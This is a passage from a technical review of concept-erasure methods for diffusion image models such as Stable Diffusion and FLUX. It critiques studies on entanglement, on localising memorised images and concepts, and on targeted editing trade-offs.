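On SD-XL, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD on three targets. Neighbour preservation fell as κ rose, from 90.9% for the cat (κ = 0.65) to 85.0% for the castle (0.72) and 77.1% for the dog (0.92). The castle was the least entangled of the main targets in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but is far more entangled in SD-XL, so κ depends on the model as well as the concept.

FLUX has no matching cross-attention layer, and a substitute measure of overlap gave values near 1 even for an airplane and a teapot. Yet when ESD erased the dog, cat or castle concept from FLUX.1-schnell, neighbouring concepts kept only 36% to 41% of their accuracy, while controls kept at least 95%. Evidently, erasure can damage neighbouring concepts even though FLUX's T5 text vectors don't overlap.

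### When the neighbour is a kind of target

The five neighbours of the concept "dog" are all dogs themselves (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever). STEREO preserved only 1.8% of their accuracy, which counts as severe collateral damage by this measure. Saha and colleagues would count the same result as a success, because their benchmark counts any surviving member of an erased category as a failure. Someone who wants a model to generate no dogs would prefer STEREO's result to ESD's.

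The same ambiguity affects κ. Mares, ponies and stallions are horses, and each covers at least 66% of the horse region, compared with 41% for donkeys, 30% for zebras and 22% for mules. Foals are also horses but cover only 38%. Part of the trade-off therefore exists because the instructions to remove horses and to keep mares conflict, and they would conflict however the model stored the two concepts.

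Category membership doesn't explain all the variation in κ, though. The snake's seven neighbours are all snakes, but its κ is only 0.37. Damage also reached neighbours outside the target's category in the NetFive experiments and in work by Amara and colleagues.

CLIP has to make these fine distinctions, and its reliability is uncertain. Wang and colleagues tested it on 500 pictures of the five main targets, and it recognised 97%. But that test involved telling dogs from cats, bears, horses and castles, which is much easier than telling a dog from a labrador. If an edited model responds to "a dog" with a picture that CLIP labels "labrador", the dog counts as erased. CLIP gave the intended label to only about 70% of the unedited model's pictures of neighbours and controls for the main targets, and to 31% of those for the snake.

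### The value of L

Wang and colleagues also tested the bound by measuring how far neighbour activations moved. With STEREO, the distance was 75.9 for the castle and between 233 and 257 for the four animals. They then calculated the value of L that would make the bound equal each measured distance. The five values lie between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and Wang and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that STEREO operates close to the limit.

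This calculation finds L by assuming that the bound is exact, so the result can't confirm the bound. A separate estimate of L, from comparing prompts in the unedited model, is 0.174, about 50 times as large. With that value, the minimum for the dog is about 5, far below STEREO's 257. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between local and overall smoothness. A simpler explanation is that the two values of L aren't in the same units. The separate estimate uses activations averaged over image positions, while the STEREO distances come from a later layer and keep every position, which makes them larger.

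The consistency also depends on combining κ from the middle of the UNet with distances from the later layer, but the theorem requires both to come from the same place. With the κ values the paper reports for the later layer, the required L ranges from 0.0015 for the cat to 0.0050 for the castle, more than a threefold difference.

The calculation also departs from the theorem by setting ε to 3.5%, STEREO's average over indirect prompts, whereas the theorem defines ε by the worst prompt. If even one prompt still produced the target every time, ε would be 1 and the bound would require no disturbance.

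### Entanglement as shared information

Another approach measures entanglement using information instead of distance. Mutual information, I(A; B), is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if A and B are independent.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a limit of this kind for representations, such as word vectors, but not for image generators. Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z the representation after erasure. If Z contains no information about A, then

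I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely words in four pairs, such as "king" and "queen", and A is gender. Identifying a word takes three bits, of which gender accounts for one. Erasure can keep at most two bits, enough to identify the pair. The unavoidable loss is therefore only the information about gender. The proof assumes a finite set of representations and that no representation belongs to two values of the concept, so it doesn't describe regions that overlap.

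Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, apply the idea to image generation. With C recording whether a prompt contains the target concept, they define the concept's entanglement as

E(c) = I(C; X₋c)

where X₋c stands for pictures from prompts that don't explicitly mention the concept. They state that the damage to other pictures must be at least f(E(c)), where f is some increasing function.

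If "contains" means "names", C is always 0 for these prompts. A constant carries no information, so E(c) would be zero for every concept. The definition could work if C recorded whether the picture shows the concept, or whether the prompt implies it.

Even then, the theorem gives little idea of how much damage to expect, because Fu and colleagues don't specify f and only sketch a proof. In a related theorem, damage plus a multiple of the remaining information must exceed a constant, but they don't give its value either. They argue that the model has limited capacity and that erasure must change weights that other prompts also use, which assumes from the start that weights are entangled. Their experiments compare erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, not concepts with different values of E(c), so they don't test the predicted relation.

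Their criterion for erasure also differs from robust erasure as Wang and colleagues define it, because it requires pictures to have the same distribution whether or not the prompt contains the concept. A model could meet this criterion and still draw horses in 5% of pictures, with or without horses in the prompt.

### Overlapping activations and separate weights

Wang and colleagues' theorem is about activations, not weights. If it held as stated, it would apply even to a model in which every concept had its own weights, so finding those weights would not make clean removal possible.

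But the proof's extra assumption fails when concepts use separate weights. Suppose only horse prompts use one group of weights, only donkey prompts use another, and both groups send similar activations to a later layer. Overlap at that layer would be high, yet deleting the horse weights would not affect donkey prompts. Concepts can also share weights without overlapping, as in the one-row matrix, where two concepts had completely separate directions but depended on the same two weights. The value of κ is therefore not evidence for or against the localisation hypothesis.

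The 13 methods don't settle whether overlap limits how cleanly a concept can be removed either. They retrain weights, rewrite them with a formula or intervene during generation, and none simply deletes selected weights, as CAD and ConceptPrune do.

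## Does successful erasure show where a concept was stored?

Zeroing a few weights can stop a diffusion model from drawing parachutes, but the resulting pictures don't show whether those weights contained the model's knowledge of what a parachute looks like or only connected the word "parachute" to knowledge that is stored elsewhere and still intact.

Suppose a toy model has one weight, a, that passes on the word and another, b, that supplies the shape. The concept then appears with strength

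J = ab, with a = 2 and b = 3

Deleting either weight lowers J from 6 to 0. CAD's attribution score, the weight multiplied by its gradient, is also the same for both weights (2 × 3 for a and 3 × 2 for b). A researcher who searched only the layer containing a would find that deleting a erases the concept completely, and could easily conclude that a stored the shape.

The difference appears only if another prompt can reach the shape. Suppose one does so through a third weight, which the word "parachute" never uses. That prompt still produces a parachute after a is deleted, but no prompt does after b is deleted. Leakage may be an everyday example of this, as when a prompt for a jockey at a racetrack brings back an erased horse.

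### Why memorised pictures are a sharper test

If a horse appears after erasure, it can be hard to say whether the old knowledge survived or the model assembled something horse-like from donkeys and zebras. A memorised training picture is much less ambiguous, because researchers know exactly what the model stored. They have published 500 captions that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a picture from its training set, whatever random noise it starts from. The model reproduces either the whole picture (a verbatim copy) or only part of it, such as the layout or one object (a template copy).

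Researchers measure copying with SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images. It gives a similarity score of up to 1, and a score above 0.7 counts as a copy.

Results for memorised pictures may not carry over to concepts, because a memorised picture is much narrower than a concept. Removing one photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, including similar ones.

### Single neurons that trigger a picture

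Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched for the neurons behind each memorised picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They looked in the value layers of cross-attention, in the first half and the middle of the UNet. Their method, NeMo, has two stages:

1. It switches off neurons that respond to the caption far more or less strongly than they do to ordinary captions, together with the most active neurons if necessary. It widens the selection until the copying stops.
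2. It switches the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. It keeps a neuron in the final set only if the copying returns without it switched off.

NeMo checks whether copying has stopped by comparing the network's first noise predictions from ten different starting points, without generating finished pictures. With a memorised caption, these predictions are already similar because they all lead towards the same picture.

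In these 2024 experiments, the median number of selected neurons was 4 for verbatim copies and 21 for template copies. A single neuron was enough for 28 of the verbatim captions, and five or fewer were enough for two thirds of them. Switching off the selected neurons cut the median similarity to the original picture from 0.83 to 0.09 for verbatim copies. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. The CAD experiments lack this kind of control, which rules out the possibility that losing any four neurons would stop the copying.

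The edit also did little general damage. Even with 750 neurons switched off, the FID on COCO captions hardly changed.

This is an impressive result by the standard of the localisation hypothesis, but it doesn't mean that a neuron stores a picture. One neuron in these layers has 768 incoming weights, while the latent that Stable Diffusion 1.4 expands into a picture has 16,384 numbers. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network, such as convolutional and feed-forward layers, carry it out.

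Some neurons also trigger several pictures. Neuron 25 in the first value layer is involved in copies of various pictures of people, and neuron 221 in copies of podcast covers. Together they account for 17% of the verbatim captions. Not every picture is tied to a small set of neurons. About a third of the template captions involve 50 or more, and in a few cases switching off more than 100 doesn't stop the copying.

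### A region that memorised pictures share

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, searched the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead. Like ConceptPrune, they scored each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input. They drew ten sets of ten captions from the 500. For each set, they selected the weights whose scores were in the top 1% of their row and higher than their scores for an empty prompt.

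Each selection contained less than 1% of the weights in the matrices searched, and the ten selections overlapped heavily, particularly in the early and late blocks of the UNet. Chavhan and colleagues then made ten edited models, each with one selection set to zero, and tested them on captions they had not used to choose the weights. All ten models copied less than the original, so those weights affect copying well beyond the ten pictures used to find them. Similar edits also reduced copying in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

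The overlap is weaker evidence. A large weight tends to score highly for any prompt, because its size is part of every score. Sets of ordinary captions might therefore select many of the same weights. Comparing with an empty prompt doesn't rule this out, since large weights could also respond more strongly to any caption than to none.

In another test, Chavhan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on pictures from ImageNette, repeating 100 of them 50 times each. A search for copied pictures found that the model had memorised eight of those 100. After the same kind of pruning, the search found none. This shows that the method also works on newly memorised pictures, although it selected the weights again and may not have chosen the same region.

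The two 2024 studies are hard to reconcile if deletion reveals storage. NeMo would place a picture in a handful of cross-attention neurons, and the other study would place pictures from the same list in feed-forward weights. More plausibly, the two edits interrupt the path from caption to picture at different points. The model can't hold a complete, independent copy in each place, because deleting one would leave the other working.

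### Testing whether a picture has one location

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on NeMo, re-examined both kinds of pruning in *Finding DoRI*. With the original captions, pruning looked successful in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's copying rate for pictures it had memorised verbatim fell from 98% to 20% with NeMo and to 0% with feed-forward pruning. But the pruned models still contained most of these pictures and could reproduce them from other inputs. The same test did not make the original model reproduce pictures it had not memorised.

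This shows that pruning had not removed everything needed to draw the pictures. They could still be stored in a small group of weights that neither method had found, so the result doesn't show that they were spread throughout the model. To test locality more directly, Kowalczuk and colleagues took 100 different text inputs that all produced the same memorised picture and compared them at three levels.

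| Level | Measurement | Expected if memorisation is local | Result in Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | distance between pairs of inputs | inputs for one picture are close together | they are further apart than random inputs |
| Activations | distance between a layer's activations at the first denoising step, with the same starting noise | much smaller for one picture than for 100 different memorised pictures | about the same, or slightly smaller in the feed-forward layers |
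| Weights | number of weights selected for both of two inputs, divided by the number selected for either | high for one picture, and higher than for different pictures | below 0.6 in most layers for feed-forward pruning, and about 0.6 in NeMo's first layer; similar for different pictures |

The result for inputs is the least informative about storage, because many inputs can lead to one small store, just as several weights could lead to b in the toy model. The inputs were also widely scattered at the start of the experiment, so it is less surprising that they ended up far apart.

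The activation test has a similar problem in the value layers. A value vector is the text vector multiplied by a matrix, so very different inputs will usually give very different values, whatever picture they produce. The feed-forward layers are a better test because they process the image, and the activations there differed almost as much between inputs that produced the same picture as between inputs that produced different ones. Kowalczuk and colleagues found a similar pattern in the rest of the UNet.

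But an overall distance can miss a small shared component. Suppose a layer has 1,280 activations that all vary equally between inputs, and five of them become identical across the inputs that produce the memorised picture. The distance would fall by only about 0.2%. A picture that depended on those five activations would look non-local by this measure.

The weight test comes closest to the localisation hypothesis. NeMo's agreement is about 0.6 in the first layer, where it finds most of its neurons, and above 0.8 in every later layer. The higher figures seem to support locality but are less meaningful, because Kowalczuk and colleagues count it as perfect agreement when NeMo selects nothing in a layer for either input, and it selects nothing in three of the seven layers examined.

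An agreement of 0.6 is far above chance, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an agreement of only about 0.005. But the weights selected for two inputs for the same picture agree no better than those selected for captions for two different pictures, which counts against locality. The selected weights seem to have more to do with copying in general than with any particular picture, which fits the shared region that Chavhan and colleagues described. This result also means that the selection methods are poor at finding where an individual picture is stored. Both methods choose weights largely by their activations, so the weight test isn't independent of the activation test.

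Stronger pruning gives more direct evidence. When Kowalczuk and colleagues pruned 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1%, they removed the memorised pictures but made the model substantially worse at generating other images. With NeMo, even repeated rounds of selection failed to remove the pictures reliably. Under the localisation hypothesis, a small deletion should have removed them without much damage, though a better way of choosing weights might still achieve this.

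Kowalczuk and colleagues also retrained all the model's weights, which permanently removed nearly all the memorised images without harming general image quality. Training small add-on matrices instead did not work. They take this as a sign that removal requires changes to the whole model. But the size of a successful edit, large or small, doesn't show how widely the images were stored. The plain-language summary of *Finding DoRI* describes memorised images as "spread out everywhere", which goes further than the experiments support. The experiments show convincingly that two pruning methods missed what they were supposed to delete, but they don't rule out a small store that nobody has found.

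### Different weights, same erasure

CAD provides related evidence for whole concepts. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the negative components of a class, the weights that suppress it, using five real photographs of the class that ResNet-50 recognised correctly. They set J to the negative of the ordinary training loss, so that J is high when the model predicts the noise in those photographs well. They then zeroed the weights with the most negative scores.

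In their 2024 experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this made all five classes easier to generate.

| Class | Accuracy before and after | Other nine classes before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% → 27.6% | 86.1% → 82.4% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% → 98.2% | 79.2% → 76.3% |
| Church | 76.2% → 93.8% | 78.4% → 74.4% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% → 94.6% | 78.1% → 77.3% |
| Tench | 80.4% → 93.4% | 77.9% → 77.6% |

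The same kind of edit raised the number of exposed body parts detected on the I2P prompts from 798 to 991. The effect was less consistent in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where accuracy rose from 63.2% to 96.4% on the parachute but only from 15.6% to 18.6% on the cassette player.

The simplest explanation is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 already had the knowledge to draw a recognisable chain saw nearly every time but often failed to use it. If so, a low score doesn't mean that the knowledge is missing, in either an intact or an edited model. This explanation isn't certain, because the choice of which weights to delete can itself carry information. In 2023, Liu and colleagues got Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw an unfamiliar cat just by choosing which weights to delete.

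Negative components can also erase a concept. In the 2024 scaling experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, doubling them worked almost as well as zeroing the positive components. CAD's own linear approximation explains why both edits can work. A small change δ in a weight w changes J by about δ · ∂J/∂w, and the attribution score α is w · ∂J/∂w. Therefore:

- zeroing the weight (δ = −w) changes J by about −α
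- doubling the weight (δ = w) changes J by about +α

Zeroing a weight with a score of 6 and doubling one with a score of −6 should each lower J by 6. An experimenter who sees only that J has fallen, or that the parachutes have disappeared from the images, can't tell which edit caused it.

The damage to other classes is also weak evidence of which weights changed. Both edits did the least damage when erasing the golf ball (3 points for zeroing, 2 for doubling) and the most when erasing the garbage truck (13 and 15). The edits differed most for the chain saw, at 7 points for zeroing and 13 for doubling. Much of the damage seems to depend on which concept is erased, even when the edits change different weights.

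### Edits outside the located layers

If erasure worked only where a localisation method had found a concept, that would be better evidence that the concept was stored there. Research on language models suggests that erasure often works in other places too.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They used causal tracing to find the layers that carried each fact. Then they used ROME, a method that rewrites one feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a false answer. If p is the probability of the false answer before the edit and p′ the probability afterwards, the success of the edit is

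(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

so 1 means that the model is now certain of the false answer. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last, layer 28. Yet causal tracing placed many of the facts well away from layer 6, for example in layers 16 to 20. For edits at layer 6, the correlation between the strength of the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and for most other layers it was close to zero.

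This may be partly a ceiling effect, since there is little variation for tracing to predict if nearly every edit succeeds. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. On average, the choice of layer to edit explained 58.5% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2%.

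They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information accumulated in other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing would then correctly show which layers carry a fact in the intact model, but not where an edit must go. They also point out that researchers who edit only the location they found can't learn whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere.

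Diffusion models seem at first to behave differently. In 2023, Basu and colleagues applied their closed-form edit to each self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The edit worked in the first layer, which causal tracing had identified, and had no useful effect in any of the other 11, whether the aim was to remove an object or a style or to update a fact. In 2024, Basu and colleagues reported that editing only the cross-attention layers they had located in the UNet worked better than editing every cross-attention layer.

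The disagreement may come from the different strengths of the edits. ROME searches for a change that makes the language model give the new answer, so the change can be large enough to override other layers. Basu and colleagues only replace what a layer produces for "Van Gogh" with what it would have produced for "painting". By the second layer, information about Van Gogh has already started to spread to later words in the prompt, and some of it bypasses the edited matrix. Their substitution might therefore fail even in a layer that matters, where a stronger edit might succeed.

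In the UNet comparison, editing every cross-attention layer changes more of the model than editing a few, so it has more opportunities to do harm. The smaller edit works better, but that isn't evidence that the other layers contain nothing about the concept.

Other results in diffusion models look more like those of Hase and colleagues. UCE, ESD and CAD all erase concepts by editing the UNet, without changing the text-encoder layer that Basu and colleagues identified. In 2026, Li and colleagues suppressed concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training randomly chosen modules, although less completely than by training the modules they had located. Edits can evidently also fail at layers that do control a concept. In 2024, Basu and colleagues found layers in DeepFloyd that controlled individual styles and facts, but their closed-form edits there did not work well. They attributed this to the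 T5 text encoder, because their edit changes the mapping for only one of the tokens that carry the subject.

### The argument from adversarial prompts

In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues tested CAD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring an erased concept back. These prompts generally worked less well against CAD than against ConceptPrune or ESD. Nguyen and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that CAD merely disconnected the word "parachute" from the model's knowledge of parachutes. If it had, unusual prompts should be able to recover the concept. They conclude that CAD correctly identified the few components that store the knowledge.

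Attacking the edited model is the right kind of test because it tries other routes to the concept, and resistance to attack is better evidence than a low score on ordinary prompts. But RECE resisted the attacks about as well as CAD, and better for parachutes and tench. RECE rewrites matrices in the cross-attention layers, while CAD's main edits for objects delete weights in the feed-forward layers. If resistance showed where the knowledge was, the knowledge would have to be in two different places. The strongest attacks also often succeeded against both methods, so neither had removed everything the model needed to draw the concept.

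A failed attack is difficult to interpret. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested pruned models with both their own method and an existing attack from concept-erasure research. The attack did not bring back the memorised pictures, although their own method showed that most of them were still there. The attack alone would have given the same kind of evidence for deletion that Nguyen and colleagues have for CAD.

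## What does entanglement mean for editing a model?

Someone who wants to remove an artist's style from a model needs an edit that removes that style and leaves similar styles alone. Knowing where the model stores the style helps only if changing those weights does less harm than changing the others.

### Training only the located blocks

Zarei and colleagues tested this in 2025 on the transformer PixArt-α by training only the blocks that their attention measure ranked highest for a concept. To remove concepts, they used an existing method, concept ablation. It generates a picture from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a character running", and trains the model with the ordinary denoising loss to match such pictures to captions like "a photo of the Batman running". After training, prompts that name Batman produce a generic character.

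They applied this to the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-α reproduces best, training five of the 28 blocks for each artist. Training all 28 blocks removed the styles about equally well, but training five preserved related concepts and general image quality better, was 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

They also taught the model new subjects, such as one particular dog, from a few photographs, by training the nine blocks that ranked highest for dogs in general. The resulting model followed prompts such as "a [V] dog in origami style" more closely than a fully fine-tuned one, and its images of huskies and golden retrievers stayed truer to those breeds. But the scores measured agreement with the prompt, preservation of other breeds and general image quality, all of which could also improve if the model had learned the new dog less well.

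Both comparisons were with training every block, so they don't show whether training five other blocks would have worked as well. Changing fewer weights may do less harm regardless of which ones are changed. Li and colleagues compared training the located modules with training random ones in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training the located modules removed more of the target but preserved general image generation no better.

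An editor also has to decide how many blocks to train. The attention measure ranks the blocks but doesn't give a cut-off, so Zarei and colleagues had to find one by generating pictures and scoring them.

### Training only the located weights

Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, select single weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compute the gradient of the loss on pictures of the target and mark the weights whose gradient exceeds a threshold. They then train an adapter, a pair of small matrices A and B whose product adds to a frozen weight matrix W:

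h = Wx + ((BA) ⊙ M)x

Here x is the layer's input and h is its output. The mask M is 1 for marked weights and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, so the adapter can change only the marked weights.

The training loss has two terms. One trains the adapted model to respond to the target's name as the original model responds to a replacement concept. The other trains it to match the original model on pictures of the concepts that should be preserved.

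In its main results on UnlearnCanvas, SPARE removed the target style from 99.96% of pictures, and a classifier recognised 99.45% of the other styles. For objects, the figures were 98.55% and 97.88%. However, Mola and colleagues did not use the mask in these tests, so the results are not evidence for localisation.

Smaller experiments on ten styles compared an adapter without a mask to one that could change only half the weights. They also varied what the second loss term protected.

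| What training protected | Weights the adapter could change | Target style removed | Other styles recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| other UnlearnCanvas concepts | all | 98.4% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| other UnlearnCanvas concepts | half | 100% | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| ImageNette objects, no styles | all | 100% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| ImageNette objects, no styles | half | 100% | 92.4% | 95.4% |
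| almost nothing | all | 99.0% | 89.8% | 95.9% |
| almost nothing | half | 99.6% | 89.9% | 96.0% |

The mask changed the preservation scores by less than half a point on average, while leaving other styles out of the protected set lowered their scores by about six points. For someone editing a model with this method, the choice of what to protect therefore matters far more than the choice of which half of the weights to train. Selecting far fewer weights might make more difference, since half the weights is not a precise location.

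The averages also hide large gains and losses. With only ImageNette objects protected, the mask raised recognition of the other styles from 76.0% to 86.0% when the target was crayon, but lowered it from 97.6% to 92.9% when the target was cubism. Mola and colleagues suggest that weights important to one style may also be important to similar styles. They propose excluding weights that also have large gradients for the concepts to be preserved.

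An editor can also choose which denoising steps to train on. Mola and colleagues switched prompts partway through generation to find the steps at which the target and its replacement diverge. For seven pairs of styles, they then trained briefly on those steps alone. The target remained recognisable in 31% of pictures on average, compared with 37% after training on all steps. Training on the chosen steps worked better for four pairs and worse for two.

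In an edit that replaced Colin Powell with Barack Obama, training on the later denoising steps also kept the pose and colours closer to the original pictures. But the model uses the same weights at every step, so an edit trained on only some steps still affects all of them.

### Removing only what the target doesn't share

CARE, by Upman and colleagues, changes the direction of the edit instead of its location. It builds on AdaVD, which records the value vector t that the target's name produces in a cross-attention layer. During generation, AdaVD removes the part of each prompt's value vectors that points along t. If Snoopy's vector also encodes cartoon style, removing that part affects Mickey Mouse too.

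CARE first records the value vectors of a few concepts to preserve, called anchors. With these M vectors as the rows of a matrix B, it replaces t with

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

This shrinks the parts of t that point in directions the anchors use heavily. The number γ limits the shrinking. The edit to a value vector v is then

v′ = v − g (d·v / d·d) d

where g is near zero unless v resembles the target.

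Suppose vectors have two entries, the first for "cartoon" and the second for "Snoopy". Let t = (1, 1), with a single anchor at (2, 0) and γ = 1. Then d = (0.2, 1). If g is 1 for both concepts, the two methods give:

| | Before | After AdaVD | After CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.77, −0.15) |
| The anchor | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (1.92, −0.38) |

CARE removes the Snoopy entry, overshooting slightly, and keeps most of the cartoon entry. As γ approaches zero, d approaches (0, 1) and the anchor stops moving.

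On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE usually removed the target concept more completely than AdaVD did and changed pictures of neighbouring concepts less. In the table, a lower CLIP score means more complete removal, and a lower FID means pictures of the neighbour changed less.

| Target | Target's CLIP score, unedited | AdaVD | CARE | Neighbour | Neighbour's FID, AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
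| Van Gogh | 29.2 | 24.9 | 23.6 | Caravaggio | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Bruce Lee | 30.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 | Tom Cruise | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Melania Trump | 29.8 | 23.3 | 21.9 | Anne Hathaway | 6.5 | 6.9 |

When the target was Bruce Lee, CARE changed all four of the other celebrities less. When the target was Melania Trump, it changed three of the four less. Upman and colleagues call Bruce Lee "separable" and Melania Trump "entangled", but they don't measure the overlap separately, so this explanation of the difference is untested.

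In their tests, γ behaved more like a switch than the gradual control between erasure and preservation they describe. At γ = 0.1, Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 30.0, so the edit had done almost nothing. At 0.2 it was 17.2, and raising γ further to 1 made little difference to erasure.

The choice of anchors also matters, and the target's nearest neighbours may not give the best compromise between removing the target and preserving other concepts. With anchors closely related to Bruce Lee, his score fell only to 22.9, and Tom Cruise's FID was 10.0. With anchors chosen to be distinct from the target, Lee's score fell to 17.2, and Cruise's FID was 6.5. If the anchors resemble the target too closely, the method protects part of what it is supposed to remove.

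CARE also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the model can switch CARE off. It suits a company that runs the model on its own servers better than one that releases the weights.

### Restricting the edit to little-used directions

*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights, using a formula, as UCE does, to redirect the target's name in the key and value matrices. UCE balances erasure against preservation, whereas HOSE allows changes only in directions that the preserved concepts hardly use.

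To find those directions for general content, HOSE puts the text vectors of a sample of COCO captions in the columns of a matrix C and computes the eigenvectors of CCᵀ. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction along which the caption vectors have large components. HOSE keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold and uses them to build a matrix P that projects inputs onto their directions. The change to a weight matrix is ΔP, so if an input x has no component in the directions HOSE keeps, Px = 0 and the output for x stays the same.

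This protection weakens the edit when the difference between the target and its replacement lies mostly in heavily used directions, because little of that difference remains for the edit to use.

HOSE is called "hierarchical" because its threshold varies with the depth of the UNet's layers. The threshold is strict in shallow layers, which Wei and colleagues associate with textures and edges, and looser in deeper layers, which they associate with particular concepts. They tested the parts of the method by erasing nudity and violence from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

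| Version | Exposed body parts | CLIP score on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| unedited model | 560 | 26.38 |
| no restriction on direction | 159 | 23.98 |
| restricted, same treatment for all layers | 109 | 25.98 |
| restricted, three thresholds by depth | 116 | 26.12 |

Restricting the direction accounts for most of the improvement. The separate thresholds add 0.14 to the CLIP score and leave seven more detections.

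The method was less successful with some objects. Wei and colleagues erased five ImageNette classes one at a time and used an object detector to measure the effect.

| Erased class | Fall in detection of that class | Largest fall in another class |
|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Church | 90.1% | 2.8% |
| English springer | 83.3% | 2.8% |
| Tench | 63.9% | 11.1% (cassette player and church) |
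| Cassette player | 55.6% | 5.6% (English springer and tench) |

They attribute the cassette player's survival to its overlap with other electronic devices. That would fit the downside of the restriction, because ordinary captions mention many such devices. But the table omits the starting detection rates, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws cassette players badly even before editing. If the falls are in percentage points, a low starting rate would limit how far detection could fall.

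For the tench, they suggest that the edit also suppressed visual features such as repetitive textures and watery backgrounds. Losing a watery background doesn't clearly explain the harm to cassette players. The damage may also be smaller than it looks. Nearly all the figures are multiples of 2.78%, as they would be if each class had 36 pictures. A fall of 11.1% would then be only four pictures.

Other methods have erased cassette players and tench more completely. In 2024 tests by Nguyen and colleagues that included both classes, UCE and CAD removed nearly all of their targets from the same model, although the tests used a different classifier to check the images. HOSE's two failures are therefore better evidence about its restriction than about any general limit on removing these classes.

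### Removing many concepts

Damage tends to grow with the number of edits. Upman and colleagues report tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which pictures of Pikachu changed more as Mickey and then SpongeBob were erased along with Snoopy. Pikachu's FID rose from 23.9 to 31.8 and then 39.8 with SPM, but was much lower with AdaVD, at 5.8, 5.8 and 6.9.

The growth is likely to be worst for features that the targets share. Suppose each of 50 edits shifts the model's output for "person" by 2% of its length. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total is about √50 × 2%, or 14%. If all 50 edits remove the same features, the shifts add up to 50 × 2%, or 100%.

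In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (AAAI 2026), Tu, Li and colleagues show pictures that fit this pattern. As they erased 10, 30 and then 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model became visibly worse at drawing an ordinary person.

Their remedy uses a hierarchy of concepts. A language model sorts the targets into groups with a common parent, such as "bird" for the jay, macaw and bald eagle. Each group shares one adapter. Training the adapter reduces the attention between the targets' names and the parts of a picture showing the target, while keeping denoising normal everywhere else.

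To protect the parent, Tu and colleagues fix one of the adapter's two matrices before training and train only the other. They choose the fixed matrix so that the adapter responds only to input directions at right angles to the main text vectors for "bird". Finally, they merge all the adapters into a single set of weights.

They tested the method by erasing 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together. They kept 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects for comparison.

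| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Erased objects recognised | Other objects recognised | CLIP score for parent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 22.1 |
| UCE | 9.9% | 73.6% | 7.8% | 47.9% | 24.8 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 50.6% | 25.5 |
| SPM | 10.0% | 78.5% | 65.0% | 63.5% | 26.0 |
| Tu and colleagues | 7.5% | 83.4% | 4.2% | 65.0% | 26.1 |

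The grouping itself contributed little to preservation and mainly saved storage. With a separate adapter for each concept, the parents' CLIP score fell only from 26.2 to 26.0, while the adapters' size rose from 7.1 to 28.5 megabytes.

Fixing one matrix in the adapter helped more, but most of the benefit didn't depend on choosing its values carefully. The parents scored 25.2 with an ordinary adapter. Fixing the matrix at random values raised this to 26.1, and fixing it at right angles to the parent raised it to 26.2. Limiting how much an edit can change seems to have protected the parent almost as well as calculating which directions to avoid.

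This approach suits someone who wants to remove particular people but keep the general concept "person". It would be the wrong choice for blocking all weapons, because it is designed to preserve the parent concept, in this case "weapon".

### Reporting erasure and preservation together

It is easy to erase the target concept or preserve the others if a method doesn't have to do both. At γ = 0.05, CARE scored an FID of 4.1 on Tom Cruise, its best in that test, because it had barely erased Bruce Lee. In the test by Tu and colleagues, ESD-u removed every target celebrity, but also nearly all the others.

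Preservation scores can also mislead if they come only from unrelated concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* reports accuracy for neighbouring concepts and controls separately in Stable Diffusion 1.4, as a share of the unedited model's accuracy, averaged over five targets.

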